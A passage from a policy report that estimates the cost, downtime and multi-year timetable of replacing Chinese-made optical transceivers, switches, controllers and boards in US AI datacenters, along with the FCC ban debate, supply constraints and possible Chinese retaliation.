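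- P is the premium, the extra that an operator pays because it can buy only from trusted suppliers while other operators are trying to do the same.

The estimate assumes that every part in scope comes from an untrusted maker. A real site would have a mixture, and the cost of parts would fall roughly in proportion. If two-thirds of a site's transceivers were Chinese, for example, it would need only two-thirds as many new ones.

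### Counting and pricing transceivers

Each accelerator usually has its own network card for training traffic. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes an Nvidia rack with 72 accelerators and 72 such cards. Links inside a rack can be copper, which needs no transceivers, but copper reaches two meters at most at these speeds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*.

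In a full-speed network with two tiers of switches, each accelerator needs the equivalent of one link to the lower tier and another between the tiers. Each link has a transceiver at both ends, so that makes four transceivers per accelerator. A third tier adds two more. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft connect their largest training clusters with only two tiers, a design that needs two-thirds as many optics as one with three tiers. The rack that Patel and Nishball describe also has 36 cards for ordinary traffic, so the estimate uses five transceivers per accelerator, with a range of four to six.

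Some new switches have built-in optics, so replacing the optics means replacing the switch. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Architecture Drives Optical Interconnects; CPO in AI Data Centers Rising* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects such optics to make up only about 0.5% of the modules in AI datacenters in 2026. They will matter more at later sites, since Nvidia markets them as the efficient choice for its newer racks, according to Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman*.

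Ding and Kataria (2026), in *Opus*, use a price of $879 for a transceiver that carries 800 gigabits per second and $2,099 for one twice as fast. According to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), makers shipped over 42 million fast modules in 2025, and revenue averaged about $450 per module. Large customers evidently pay less than the prices in *Opus*, though the average includes many slower and cheaper modules.

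Forecasts for 2026 point to a similar price. TrendForce expects AI transceiver sales of $26 billion (Semiconductor Today, *AI optical transceiver market to grow 57% to US$26bn in 2026*). It also expects shipments of over 92 million transceivers, more than 60% of them at 800 gigabits or above (I-Connect007, *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%*). If nearly all the money goes to the faster ones, they cost about $470 each. The estimate uses $650, within a range of $450 to $880.

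### The premium for trusted suppliers

According to Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, Chinese makers had about two-thirds of the world's transceiver shipments in 2025 but only about 60% of revenue from transceivers used for data traffic. If both figures covered the same products, other makers' transceivers would cost about a third more on average than Chinese ones. This is only a rough indication of the price difference, because the figures cover slightly different products and makers outside China may sell more of the expensive models. The estimate uses a premium of 30%.

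The premium could be much higher if many operators had to buy at once. Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, have over 60% of the world market for transceivers at 800 gigabits and above, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. In the same article, Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint, said Western makers could not replace that volume within the next year or two. Even without a ban, component shortages are slowing the usual fall in prices, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

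AOI, an American maker, wrote in *From 800G to 1.6T* that it expects to be able to produce over 500,000 fast modules a month by the end of 2026. A single site would need about a month of that output, most of which AOI has presumably promised to other customers. The top of the range is therefore a 100% premium, which is our assumption for a severe shortage. Operators could avoid some of that premium by buying early, and Schuman reported in August 2026 that it might be time to stock up.

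### The price of lost computing time

At $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping the whole site costs 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million a day. The hourly price is hard to choose because published figures for 2026 differ by a factor of five.

| Accelerator and date | Price per hour | Cost of a full stop per day |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure for comparison | $2.00 | $4.8 million |
| Nvidia H100, actual rentals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
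| Nvidia H100, advertised, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| Nvidia B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| Nvidia B300, late November 2026 | $10.85 | $26.0 million |

The prices for the older H100 come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and those for the newer chips from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

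The cost of building a site is a useful check. A 1-gigawatt datacenter with 8,000 racks costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). With 72 accelerators per rack, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need about 1,390 racks and 167 megawatts. At the same cost per rack, it would cost about $6 billion to $10 billion to build. Spread over five years and added to the running costs, that comes to about $2 per accelerator-hour.

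At $9.52 an hour, the site would earn $8.3 billion a year and pay for itself in about a year. Some small customers may pay that much in a shortage, but an AI company that rents a whole site for years almost certainly doesn't. The estimate uses $4 an hour, a guess at what a newer chip is worth to a large customer, with a range of $2 to $9.50.

The value of lost time also depends on when the work happens. By April 2026 the H100's rental price had risen about 40% from its October level, to $2.35, according to Parameter. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, although EconoTimes recorded a weekly rise for the H100 that same month. An operator with idle accelerators loses little by taking some of them offline, but an AI company racing to finish a model could lose far more than the accelerators' rental price.

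### How long accelerators would be idle

If a technician who costs $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to swap a transceiver, clean the fiber and check the link, the labor costs $25 per transceiver. Replacing 500,000 transceivers would take 125,000 hours of work, or 13 days with 400 technicians on shift around the clock. With a day of testing, a full shutdown would last two weeks.

The operator could instead clear the site in 20 sections of 5,000 accelerators. A shift of 100 technicians would swap one section's 25,000 transceivers in about 63 hours, and with testing each section would be out of use for three days. The job would take two months, but each accelerator would be idle for three days instead of 14, because the other sections would keep running while technicians worked on one.

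Experience at OpenAI suggests that an operator could do even better. Staff rebooted four upper-tier switches during a training run on 75,000 accelerators. In the case that Araujo and colleagues show in detail, the reboot itself had no effect on the run, because the network cards had spread the traffic over many paths and stopped using those that failed. In a two-tier network, half of the transceivers are on links between switches, so technicians might replace many of those without stopping any accelerators. Older networks that can't reroute as quickly would need more downtime.

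Transceivers on the links to the servers are riskier to replace. When one on a lower-tier switch malfunctioned for about a minute, a run on 50,000 accelerators slowed by about 25% but continued. If the transceiver on a server's own network card fails, the card loses all its connections and the run can't continue. OpenAI and Microsoft rarely see this in normal operation, but replacing all 100,000 of those transceivers would create many more chances for it to happen.

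### Faults after handling

At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, 57 of 100,000 links would fail each month. Optics cause 6.7% of Alibaba's training failures, according to *SHIFT* (2025).

These rates describe links in ordinary use. Links that technicians have just handled probably fail more often, but there seems to be no published figure for this. Dust in the light's path can interrupt a link (*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives*, 2026), and Araujo and colleagues found that a technician repairing one link can disturb its neighbors. Tracing such faults in a large cluster is tedious (*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, 2025) and may end with someone cleaning or replacing the transceiver.

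The estimate assumes that 1% of the new transceivers on network cards, or 1,000 of them, are faulty, with a range of 0.2% to 5%. If each fault crashed a site-wide run and half an hour of work was lost each time, the crashes would waste 50 million accelerator-hours, worth $200 million at $4 an hour. Testing each section before it rejoins the run should prevent most of this loss. If the tests catch nine out of ten faults, the loss falls to $20 million, so a day of testing is well worth its cost.

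### The estimate for transceivers

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers per accelerator | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ordinary price of a transceiver | $450 | $650 | $880 |
| Labor per transceiver | $10 | $25 | $50 |
| Premium on the price | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Testing, disposal and administration, as a share of parts and labor | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Days each accelerator is idle | 1 | 3 | 7 |
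| Faulty transceivers on network cards | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Value of an accelerator-hour | $2 | $4 | $9.50 |

The labor, overhead, idle-time and fault figures are assumptions. With the middle figures, and work in sections, the sum is as follows.

1. Parts and labor: 500,000 × ($650 + $25) = $337.5 million.
2. Premium: 30% of the $325 million for parts = $97.5 million.
3. Testing, disposal and administration: 10% of $337.5 million = about $34 million.
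4. Planned idle time: 100,000 accelerators × 72 hours × $4 = $28.8 million.
5. Crashes from undetected faults: 100 crashes × 50,000 accelerator-hours × $4 = $20 million.

The total is about $520 million. Using all the low figures gives $220 million, and using all the high ones gives $1.6 billion. Either extreme is unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The price of a transceiver and the premium affect the total most. Moving either from its low to its high value, with the other inputs at their middle values, changes the total by about $300 million. The number of transceivers changes it by about $190 million, the fault rate and the value of an accelerator-hour by less than $100 million each, and labor by only about $20 million. An operator that wants a better estimate should therefore get binding quotes from trusted suppliers before it studies how fast its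 technicians can work.

The next table compares the three ways of doing the job, again with the middle figures.

| Method | Cost of lost time | Total | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole site | $154 million | About $620 million | Two weeks |
| Replace in sections | $49 million | About $520 million | Two months |
| Wait for the refresh cycle | Almost none extra | About $100 million | Several years |

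Stopping the whole site costs about $100 million more than working in sections but finishes six weeks sooner. The extra cost might be worth it if the government had evidence of an imminent attack. Otherwise, working in sections is clearly better, as long as the new transceivers work with the old ones at the other end of the fiber.

If the operator waits to replace the transceivers until it replaces its accelerators, it pays only the premium for trusted ones, because it would have bought and installed new transceivers anyway. That premium may also shrink by then if trusted makers build more factories. Replacing transceivers early costs more and brings few lasting benefits, because the next generation of accelerators will probably need faster transceivers, and the operator may discard the new ones along with the old accelerators.

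### The wider scopes

The second scope covers all networking and the management controllers. Ding and Kataria put an 800-gigabit switch port at $1,041, and a network with five transceivers per accelerator has about four switch ports per accelerator. The estimate assumes that large customers get a discount on switches, as they do on transceivers. The other prices in this table are rough assumptions, and they affect the estimate more than labor does.

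| Part | Number | Low price + labor | Middle price + labor | High price + labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch ports | 300,000 to 500,000 | $550 + $5 | $800 + $10 | $1,050 + $20 |
| Network cards | 150,000 | $1,000 + $50 | $1,500 + $100 | $2,500 + $200 |
| Management controllers | 25,000 | $200 + $100 | $500 + $200 | $3,000 + $400 |
| Server boards | 25,000 | $5,000 + $500 | $15,000 + $1,000 | New server |
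| Power and cooling equipment, per megawatt | 167 | $1 million + $250,000 | $2.5 million + $1 million | New site |

The estimate assumes four accelerators per server, which gives 25,000 controllers and boards. In some servers the controller is on a small removable card and is cheap to replace. In others it is a chip on the main board, and the high price covers replacing the whole board. Management controllers pose the greatest danger to model weights, but in the middle case they account for only 2% of the second scope's parts and labor. An operator worried about theft could replace them for a small fraction of the cost of new transceivers.

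Wider scopes also mean more idle time, since technicians have to open every server to reach the network cards. The estimate assumes each accelerator is idle for one week in the second scope, with a range of three days to three weeks, and for three weeks in the third, or one week in the low case.

| Middle case, in millions of dollars | Transceivers | All networking and controllers | Down to boards and power |
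|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and labor | 340 | 920 | 1,900 |
| Premium | 100 | 260 | 500 |
| Testing, disposal and administration | 30 | 90 | 190 |
| Lost computing time | 50 | 90 | 220 |
| Total | 520 | 1,360 | 2,820 |
| Range of totals | 220 to 1,600 | 600 to 4,100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

The cost of the third scope depends mostly on whether technicians can move the accelerators to new boards. Manufacturers solder the accelerators to the board in some designs, so removing an untrusted board would mean discarding working chips from a trusted maker. In that case, the operator would do better to build a new site for $6 billion to $10 billion and sell or retire the old one, so the top of the range is the price of a new site.

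### Compared with construction costs and capital spending

In the middle case, replacing the transceivers costs 5% to 9% of what the site cost to build. Replacing all networking and controllers costs 13% to 22%, and replacing everything down to boards and power costs 27% to 46%.

One outside figure roughly supports the estimate for transceivers. The research firm LightCounting expects optics to account for 3.1% of the five largest cloud providers' capital spending in 2026, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. The middle case implies that transceivers made up 3% to 5% of the site's construction cost, which may be slightly too high.

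The leading operators could afford to replace the transceivers at a single site. New transceivers for one site would cost about half a billion dollars, roughly Microsoft's capital spending for one day. The four largest operators together planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026, according to Parameter.

Replacing optics across the whole industry would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the four companies spent 3.1% of that $700 billion on optics, they would buy about $22 billion worth in 2026. Replacing all of it later, with the same extra costs as in the middle case, would cost about $35 billion, or $23 billion if only two-thirds were Chinese. Sites built in earlier years would add to this. Such a large order would also raise the price of transceivers for new datacenters, a cost that the formula for a single site leaves out.

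Delaying new sites could cost even more. The Next Web points out that a few months of lost capacity can cost far more than the components. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that an industry group has warned that a ban on Chinese optical gear could halt datacenter construction. The group has an interest in saying so, but replacement orders and new construction would compete for the same scarce parts.

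### Whether the telecom program is a guide to overruns

The telecom program's estimates grew from $1.8 billion to $4.98 billion, a factor of 2.8. The same growth would raise the middle case for transceivers to about $1.4 billion, near the top of the range.

This factor is unsuitable as a forecast because the later figure covers more carriers than the earlier one, and neither is a final cost. Carriers also had good reason to estimate high, since they must pay any costs above their allocations.

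The industry's estimate for the EU's mobile networks is 1.6 to 1.7 times the European Commission's estimate for the same work. Neither figure is a final bill, but a planner with a complete inventory could reasonably add 50% to 100% to the middle case for unexpected costs, bringing the estimate for transceivers to about $780 million to $1 billion.

The telecom program's experience is more relevant to an operator without a complete inventory. A government could easily widen a datacenter removal after the first estimate, as Congress did with the telecom program. Expanding the removal from transceivers alone to everything down to boards and power multiplies the middle estimate by more than five, a much larger increase than in the telecom estimates. A fixed list of parts to remove would do more to prevent an overrun than a better price catalog.

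### Who would pay

Under a ban on new models, operators would pay more for new equipment. Counterpoint's Shah expects companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to face higher costs and get less use out of their accelerators, The Next Web reported. Some of the extra money would go to rival suppliers. When news of the planned ban broke, shares in the American companies Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell rose 8% to 10%, although Lumentum and Marvell also sell parts to Chinese transceiver makers.

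The law would determine who pays for a removal order. Congress chose to reimburse small phone carriers, while Britain and Germany left the cost to their operators. A large AI company has a weak case for public money when the work costs about a day of its capital spending. Reimbursing the whole industry for one year's optics could cost $35 billion, seven times the telecom program's approved estimates.

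Smaller companies that rent out accelerators could struggle much more, especially if they borrowed to buy the hardware. They are the closest equivalent to the rural carriers. A government could reimburse only these smaller companies, or give them more time to replace components. Paying part of the cost up front would help more than paying invoices later, since some carriers couldn't order equipment until their reimbursements arrived.

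Operators would try to pass the cost on to customers. Spread over three years of full use, $520 million comes to about 20 cents per accelerator-hour, and $2.8 billion comes to just over a dollar. Customers might accept an extra 20 cents when accelerators are in short supply. If there were unsold servers, they could rent from a newer site that never had untrusted parts, and the operator would have to absorb the cost.

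In a rented building, the landlord usually owns the power and cooling equipment, and the tenant owns the servers and network. If they were ordered to replace the batteries, the landlord would pay for the new equipment and the tenant would bear the cost of idle accelerators, unless their lease says otherwise. Neither could expect much compensation from the original supplier, since equipment that works as promised isn't defective just because the government has added its maker to a list. The buyer would probably need a contract that specifically covers this.

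## Securing replacement parts and setting a timetable

An operator with the money for new optical transceivers still has to find a trusted maker that can deliver them. The operator could probably replace the Chinese transceivers at one large site in three to six months. Replacing them at every US site would take four to five years, because makers outside China cannot supply all the replacements and equip new datacenters at the same time.

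### A year of stalled restrictions

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had shelved a set of import restrictions, including one aimed at Chinese datacenter equipment. The department shelved them after the United States and China agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, according to Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026).

The Pentagon took a harder line. In October 2025 its second-ranking official, Stephen Feinberg, recommended adding both Innolight and Eoptolink to its list of Chinese military companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Innolight was added in June.

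On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year, with immediate effect, but they could still change or drop it. Innolight's shares fell as much as 16% the next day.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, wrote to the FCC on August 13 to ask it not to list transceivers. Within weeks, Microsoft and a few other companies met White House technology and national security officials to warn them about shortages. The meetings were first reported in November, in a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne.

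In mid-September, the FCC's final rules on equipment authorization left out transceivers, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Kwon, Lee and Cheng, 2026). This is probably weak evidence about the ban, because the rules concern equipment linked to companies already on the Covered List, and the major transceiver makers are not on it. A ban would need a new listing, which the FCC can make as soon as a national security agency issues the necessary finding. For foreign-made inverters and robots, the findings came on July 27 and the FCC listed both the next day, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The FCC can also narrow a listing quickly, as it did for inverters 23 days later (FCC, 2026).

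Congress may act before the FCC does. In September, members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, though it would not stop private datacenters from buying them. In October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the government was considering banning only transceivers that carry 3.2 terabits per second, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that this threshold was under discussion. The FCC had not announced a decision by early December, so officials who wanted to publish the ban this year have less than four weeks left.

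### What the market shares measure

Estimates of the Chinese share of the transceiver market range from 56% to two-thirds, mainly because analysts measure different things. I-Connect007 reports the research firm TrendForce's estimate of manufacturing capacity, while Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) covers revenue and units.

| What the analysts measured | Period | Chinese makers' share | Source |
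|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturing capacity | 2026 | 56% | I-Connect007 |
| Revenue from datacenter transceivers | 2025 | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from datacenter optical components | First quarter of 2026 | About 60% | Cignal AI |
| Transceivers shipped | 2025 | Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Transceivers at 800 gigabits and above | Not given | Over 60% for Innolight and Eoptolink alone | The Next Web |

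A timetable depends most on how many parts other makers could produce. TrendForce estimates that three Chinese exporters, Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, have about 46% of the world's capacity to make modules. Makers outside China have about 44% in total, so they would have to roughly double their capacity to replace the three exporters. They would have to expand even more to replace the fastest modules, which AI datacenters mostly buy.

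The amount of trusted capacity also depends on whether a ban applies to Chinese companies or to goods made in China. Innolight and Eoptolink, which are Chinese, finish many of the modules they sell to American customers in Thailand. Coherent, an American rival, makes some of its modules in China. A ban on goods made in China would cover some of Coherent's output but not the modules finished in Thailand. A ban on Chinese companies would cause a much bigger shortage. Cignal AI thinks Reuters' report suggests a ban on companies.

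### How fast other makers could expand

Innolight earned $2.6 billion from datacenter optics in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI, while AOI earned $81 million. Coherent is much larger than AOI, with about 17% of the world's transceiver revenue in 2025. Lumentum, which had about 6%, had stopped making finished modules and only recently started again, by buying Cloud Light.

Few of these companies publish dates for new capacity. AOI does, but its target of over 500,000 fast modules a month by the end of 2026 looks very ambitious. At $450 each, that many modules would bring in about $675 million a quarter, more than eight times AOI's revenue from datacenter optics at the start of the year. AOI may well have the machines by then but take much longer to get the orders, parts and trained staff needed to use them fully.

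Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, which build modules for other brands, could also expand. But Fabrinet has said shortages are already keeping its shipments below demand, and Cignal AI expects the company to need years to replace the leading Chinese makers.

Production in the United States would take longer still. Two large networking vendors, speaking anonymously, estimated that an American factory would take two to three years even if rushed, and that moving the whole supply chain might take five to ten, according to Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. The suppliers and skilled workers are mostly in Asia. A government that needs parts quickly would therefore do better to accept them from factories in Malaysia or Thailand owned by companies it trusts.

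New factories also need customers who will pay more for American-made equipment. One of the vendors said customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more, while manufacturers expect a premium of about 25%. Manufacturers also have reason to hesitate because Washington might reverse the ban six months after they build a factory. The FCC has already softened its listings of drones and inverters. The second vendor preferred the approach of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, which requires some American-made equipment. For that program, the government asked vendors what they could realistically build and assured them that buyers would pay extra for it. A similar promise to buy transceivers for several years would probably bring new factories sooner than a ban alone.

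Buyers also have to test a new supplier's modules with their own switches before they can rely on them. Many have already started. Cloud companies used to buy optics from two or three suppliers and now want five to seven, according to the research firm LightCounting, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). They are adding suppliers because of the shortage, but this would also make a ban easier to comply with.

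### Lasers and other inputs

Transceiver makers cannot meet current demand, even with the Chinese companies at full production. IEEE ComSoc puts demand at roughly 30% above supply, although the origin of that figure is unclear. It blames the gap mainly on a shortage of laser chips. Makers build these chips on wafers of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light at the wavelengths fiber carries best. The machines that grow crystal layers on these wafers are also on long back order.

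Cignal AI thinks assembly and testing would be harder to expand than laser production. Lasers still limit how many transceivers the world can make, but assembly limits how quickly other companies can take over from the Chinese ones. Innolight and Eoptolink buy many of their lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, and their signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. If a ban cut the Chinese companies' American sales, some of those lasers and chips would become available to their rivals, but the rivals would still lack the production lines to use them.

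A vendor in Fierce Network's article said that most lasers come through China, but Cignal AI says most high-end lasers come from elsewhere. Both may be right if the vendor was including cheaper lasers. An operator planning a removal should ask its suppliers where their lasers come from, because a ban that also covered Chinese lasers inside modules would be much harder to meet.

The shortages may last beyond 2027. Makers of optical transport equipment, which connects distant sites, are quoting delivery dates into 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. This equipment differs from the modules inside a datacenter, but its makers also need high-performance lasers.

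### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters of a ban mostly want to act before the dependence gets worse. Divyansh Kaushik, the policy expert who said transceivers pose a risk, argued that the supply chain should be secure from the start of the construction boom. The Republican-led House committee on China said that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres". Officials also want to avoid a repeat of the Huawei removal.

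Supporters of a ban can also argue that the dependence is dangerous even if every transceiver is harmless, because China could stop selling them. Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro called transceivers one of the largest remaining Chinese positions in the AI hardware supply chain. The supply argument may be the better one for a ban, since it doesn't require anyone to show how a transceiver could steal data. But an immediate ban would cause the same shortage in the United States as a Chinese cutoff. The argument therefore supports a ban that takes effect some years from now, with help for other makers in the meantime.

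The industry warns that a ban could delay new datacenters. ITI's John Miller told Reuters that it could nearly halt construction, because companies have already bought AI chips that would sit unused until connected. Microsoft has 35 US datacenters under construction and another 134 planned. Microsoft and other companies told officials that a slower buildout could permanently damage the American lead over China in AI. Li (2026) also warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that accelerators could sit idle if the ban comes before Western makers are ready.

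This is convincing for a broad and sudden ban, but much less so for the ban under discussion. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect 3.2-terabit transceivers to be widely installed until 2029, which gives American companies two or three years to prepare.

A ban on all "new models", without a speed threshold, would fall in between. Makers constantly revise their modules to cut costs or change a chip, and the FCC might count each revision as a new model. Cignal AI expects another round of cost cuts for 800-gigabit modules and many revisions of the 1.6-terabit ones, which are at an early stage. The ban could therefore begin to cause shortages within months, even though it sounds as if it affects only future products.

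Cignal AI also rejects the entire security case. It argues that transceivers have no outside management connection, because the switch manages them, and that many buyers encrypt the link anyway. These points may address concerns about data theft, but not about sabotage or a halt in Chinese sales.

Cignal AI adds that American companies only ever installed about $150 million of Huawei equipment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $4.98 billion in approved estimates for replacing Huawei and ZTE networks, unless it covers only a narrow class of equipment or the replacements cost far more than the originals. But Cignal AI is right that the telecom program affected mostly small carriers, while every large American cloud company uses Chinese transceivers.

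### Chinese retaliation

China has already retaliated against similar restrictions. On August 5, the day after Reuters reported the draft ban, its commerce ministry said it would review exports of drones and their main parts to the United States case by case. It also barred an American testing company from doing business in China for working with the FCC, The Next Web reported. The ministry presented this as a response to earlier measures, including the FCC's drone ban. China's response to the listing of robots and inverters the week before had involved rare earths, a group of metals that come mostly from China.

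Transceivers need rare earths for their optical isolators, which stop reflected light from disturbing the laser. Cignal AI warns that Chinese export controls could cut off isolators and disrupt indium phosphide production. TrendForce is more worried about the supply of indium phosphide wafers. Indium is not a rare earth, but China's commerce ministry has required licenses to export indium phosphide since February 2025, so the ministry could reduce the supply by approving fewer licenses.

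Both kinds of restriction would hurt most while other makers were trying to double their output. Those makers could design around some Chinese inputs and find other suppliers for the rest, but they would then have to test the new parts and get customers to approve them. A year's delay seems plausible, although nobody has published an estimate.

Withholding inputs from American makers would also hurt China. Innolight earned about 62% of its revenue in the United States in early 2026, and the leading Chinese makers depend on foreign buyers for over 90% of their revenue from 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, according to Counterpoint Research. A cutoff could also interrupt Innolight's own supply of lasers and chips. Cignal AI compares the standoff to mutually assured destruction.

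That restraint would weaken after a ban, because Beijing would have less reason to protect the trade once Innolight had lost its American customers. A ban that started late, or that left existing models on sale, would keep the restraint in place for longer and give other makers time to stock up on isolators and wafers.

Beijing also sees the transceiver ban as part of a wider campaign against China. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) describes this campaign as covering the whole AI supply chain, from chips to robots and inverters. Beijing could therefore retaliate against an unrelated industry, as it did with drones, and an operator can do little to prepare for that.

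### How growth dilutes the old stock

The American buildout is so fast that today's equipment will soon be a small part of the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If sales keep doubling at that rate, total capacity will also double about every nine months, because each nine-month period's sales will roughly equal all earlier sales combined. For example, after sales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the total is 15, and the next period adds 16.

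If the total doubles every nine months, the share that was already there at the start is:

old share after t months = 1 / 2^(t/9)

That gives a half after nine months, a quarter after 18 and a sixteenth after 36. This would happen even if operators removed nothing.

New sites dilute the share of untrusted parts only if they are built with trusted ones. Suppose two-thirds of today's capacity runs on Chinese transceivers, in line with their share of world shipments. The table shows how that share of capacity would change under four assumptions about new sites.

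| Transceivers in new sites | Today | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese ones, starting now | 67% | 17% | 4% |
| One-third Chinese, starting now | 67% | 42% | 35% |
| Two-thirds Chinese for 24 months, then none | 67% | 67% | 26% |
| Two-thirds Chinese throughout | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Partial progress achieves little. If operators halve the Chinese share in new sites but go no further, the overall share will never fall below one-third.

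Delay also raises the cost of removal. In the 24 months before the switch in the third row, total capacity would grow more than sixfold, and so would the capacity that depends on Chinese transceivers. This is the main weakness of a ban that begins at 3.2 terabits. Operators could keep filling new datacenters with Chinese 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules until at least 2028, and for as long afterward as the older models met their needs. By then a removal order would cover several times as many parts as it would today.

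Dilution is also slower if one counts transceivers instead of computing power, because each newer chip does more work. IEEE ComSoc reports a forecast that demand for transceivers and related hardware will grow by 53% to $39 billion. If the total number of transceivers grew by 53% a year, today's would still make up about 28% after three years. An operator planning the labor for a removal should use this slower rate, while a government interested in where AI companies do their computing can use the faster rate for computing power.

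A strict ban could also slow dilution. If a shortage of trusted transceivers slowed construction so that capacity doubled only every 18 months, today's sites would still make up a quarter of the total after three years, instead of a sixteenth. Even as their share shrank, the old sites would contain as many Chinese parts as before, so dilution would not protect a company that kept its best model in one of them.

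### Which sites should get trusted parts first

TrendForce's forecasts imply that makers will ship at least 55 million transceivers at 800 gigabits or above in 2026. If Innolight and Eoptolink make over 60% of them, all other companies together make at most about 22 million, including some from smaller Chinese companies.

The site with 100,000 accelerators and 500,000 transceivers would need about eight days of those other makers' entire output. Ten such sites would need almost three months of it. This is feasible in an emergency if other customers wait.

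Removing Chinese transceivers from every American datacenter is a much larger job. Makers shipped roughly 97 million fast transceivers worldwide in 2025 and 2026. If 60% were Chinese, and half of those are now in American datacenters (which is a guess), about 29 million would need replacing. That would take the other makers' entire output for 16 months, leaving none for new datacenters anywhere.

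While trusted transceivers are scarce, most of them should go to new sites. Each one means one fewer Chinese transceiver whether it goes into a new building or an old one, but replacing a module in an old building also requires labor and downtime and means discarding the old module. Ordering operators to clear their old sites first could be counterproductive if it forced new sites to buy Chinese parts.

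The exception is a running site where an attack would do unusual harm, such as the one where a company trains its most capable model. Replacing transceivers there makes sense even if this slows new construction.

### Three timetables

The durations in the table are estimates for optical transceivers in the United States. They assume that the government names the distrusted companies at the start, that other makers need two to three years to double their capacity, and that China does not cut off those makers' inputs.

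| Method | New sites use only trusted parts | Running sites | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on 3.2-terabit models only | From about 2030 | Below 5% of capacity in about 2033 | Older models stay on sale |
| Ban on all Chinese transceivers, with notice | After 2 to 3 years | Below 5% of capacity after 5 to 6 years | Other makers' capacity |
| Staged removal | After 2 to 3 years | Clear after 4 to 5 years | New sites compete for the same parts |
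| Urgent removal, one site | Not applicable | Clear after 3 to 6 months | Finding parts in a shortage |
| Urgent removal, all sites | Construction nearly stops | Clear after 1.5 to 2 years | Other makers' capacity |

The FCC could publish a ban within days, so almost all of the time in the first two rows is for factories and dilution. The FCC refused to phase in its June import ban because it feared importers would flood the market, but that risk is smaller for transceivers, since makers already sell all they can produce. The 2030 date for the narrow ban assumes that most new sites use 3.2-terabit modules by the year after the modules become widespread, and it could easily be later.

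A staged removal would begin with about six months for inventories, contracts and tests of new suppliers' modules. During the following year, operators would clear the few sites where an attack would do the most harm. They would work through the rest as supplies grew. If other makers raised their output by half each year and a quarter of it went to sites already in operation, they could deliver the 29 million replacements in just over three years. But the rest of their output might not be enough for new construction in the first year or two, in which case some new sites would open with Chinese parts that operators would have to replace later. The estimate is therefore four to five years.

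By the fourth year, many operators would be about to replace their accelerators from 2025 and 2026 anyway, along with the transceivers. A sensible order would exempt any site that the operator commits to refit or close within a year of the deadline. It would also allow some extra time at the end, because a few missing items can delay a whole site, as the rural carriers found.

Urgent removal work at one site takes two weeks if the operator shuts everything down and two months if the operator goes section by section. Finding the Chinese modules might take a month, and getting half a million trusted ones in a market this tight might take one to three more. No operator could do the same at every American site within a year, even if it were willing to stop building. If the government learned of an imminent attack, the only quick remedies would be to disconnect the sites at risk or turn them off.

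The easiest way to shorten an urgent removal is to stock replacement parts in advance. At the prices in the cost estimate, including the 30% premium, a reserve of 500,000 transceivers would cost about $420 million. Several operators could share a reserve if their switches accept the same models. As speeds increase, they would need to replace the stock every few years, or use it up in new sites and buy the next generation.

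## Carrying out the replacement and proving it is complete

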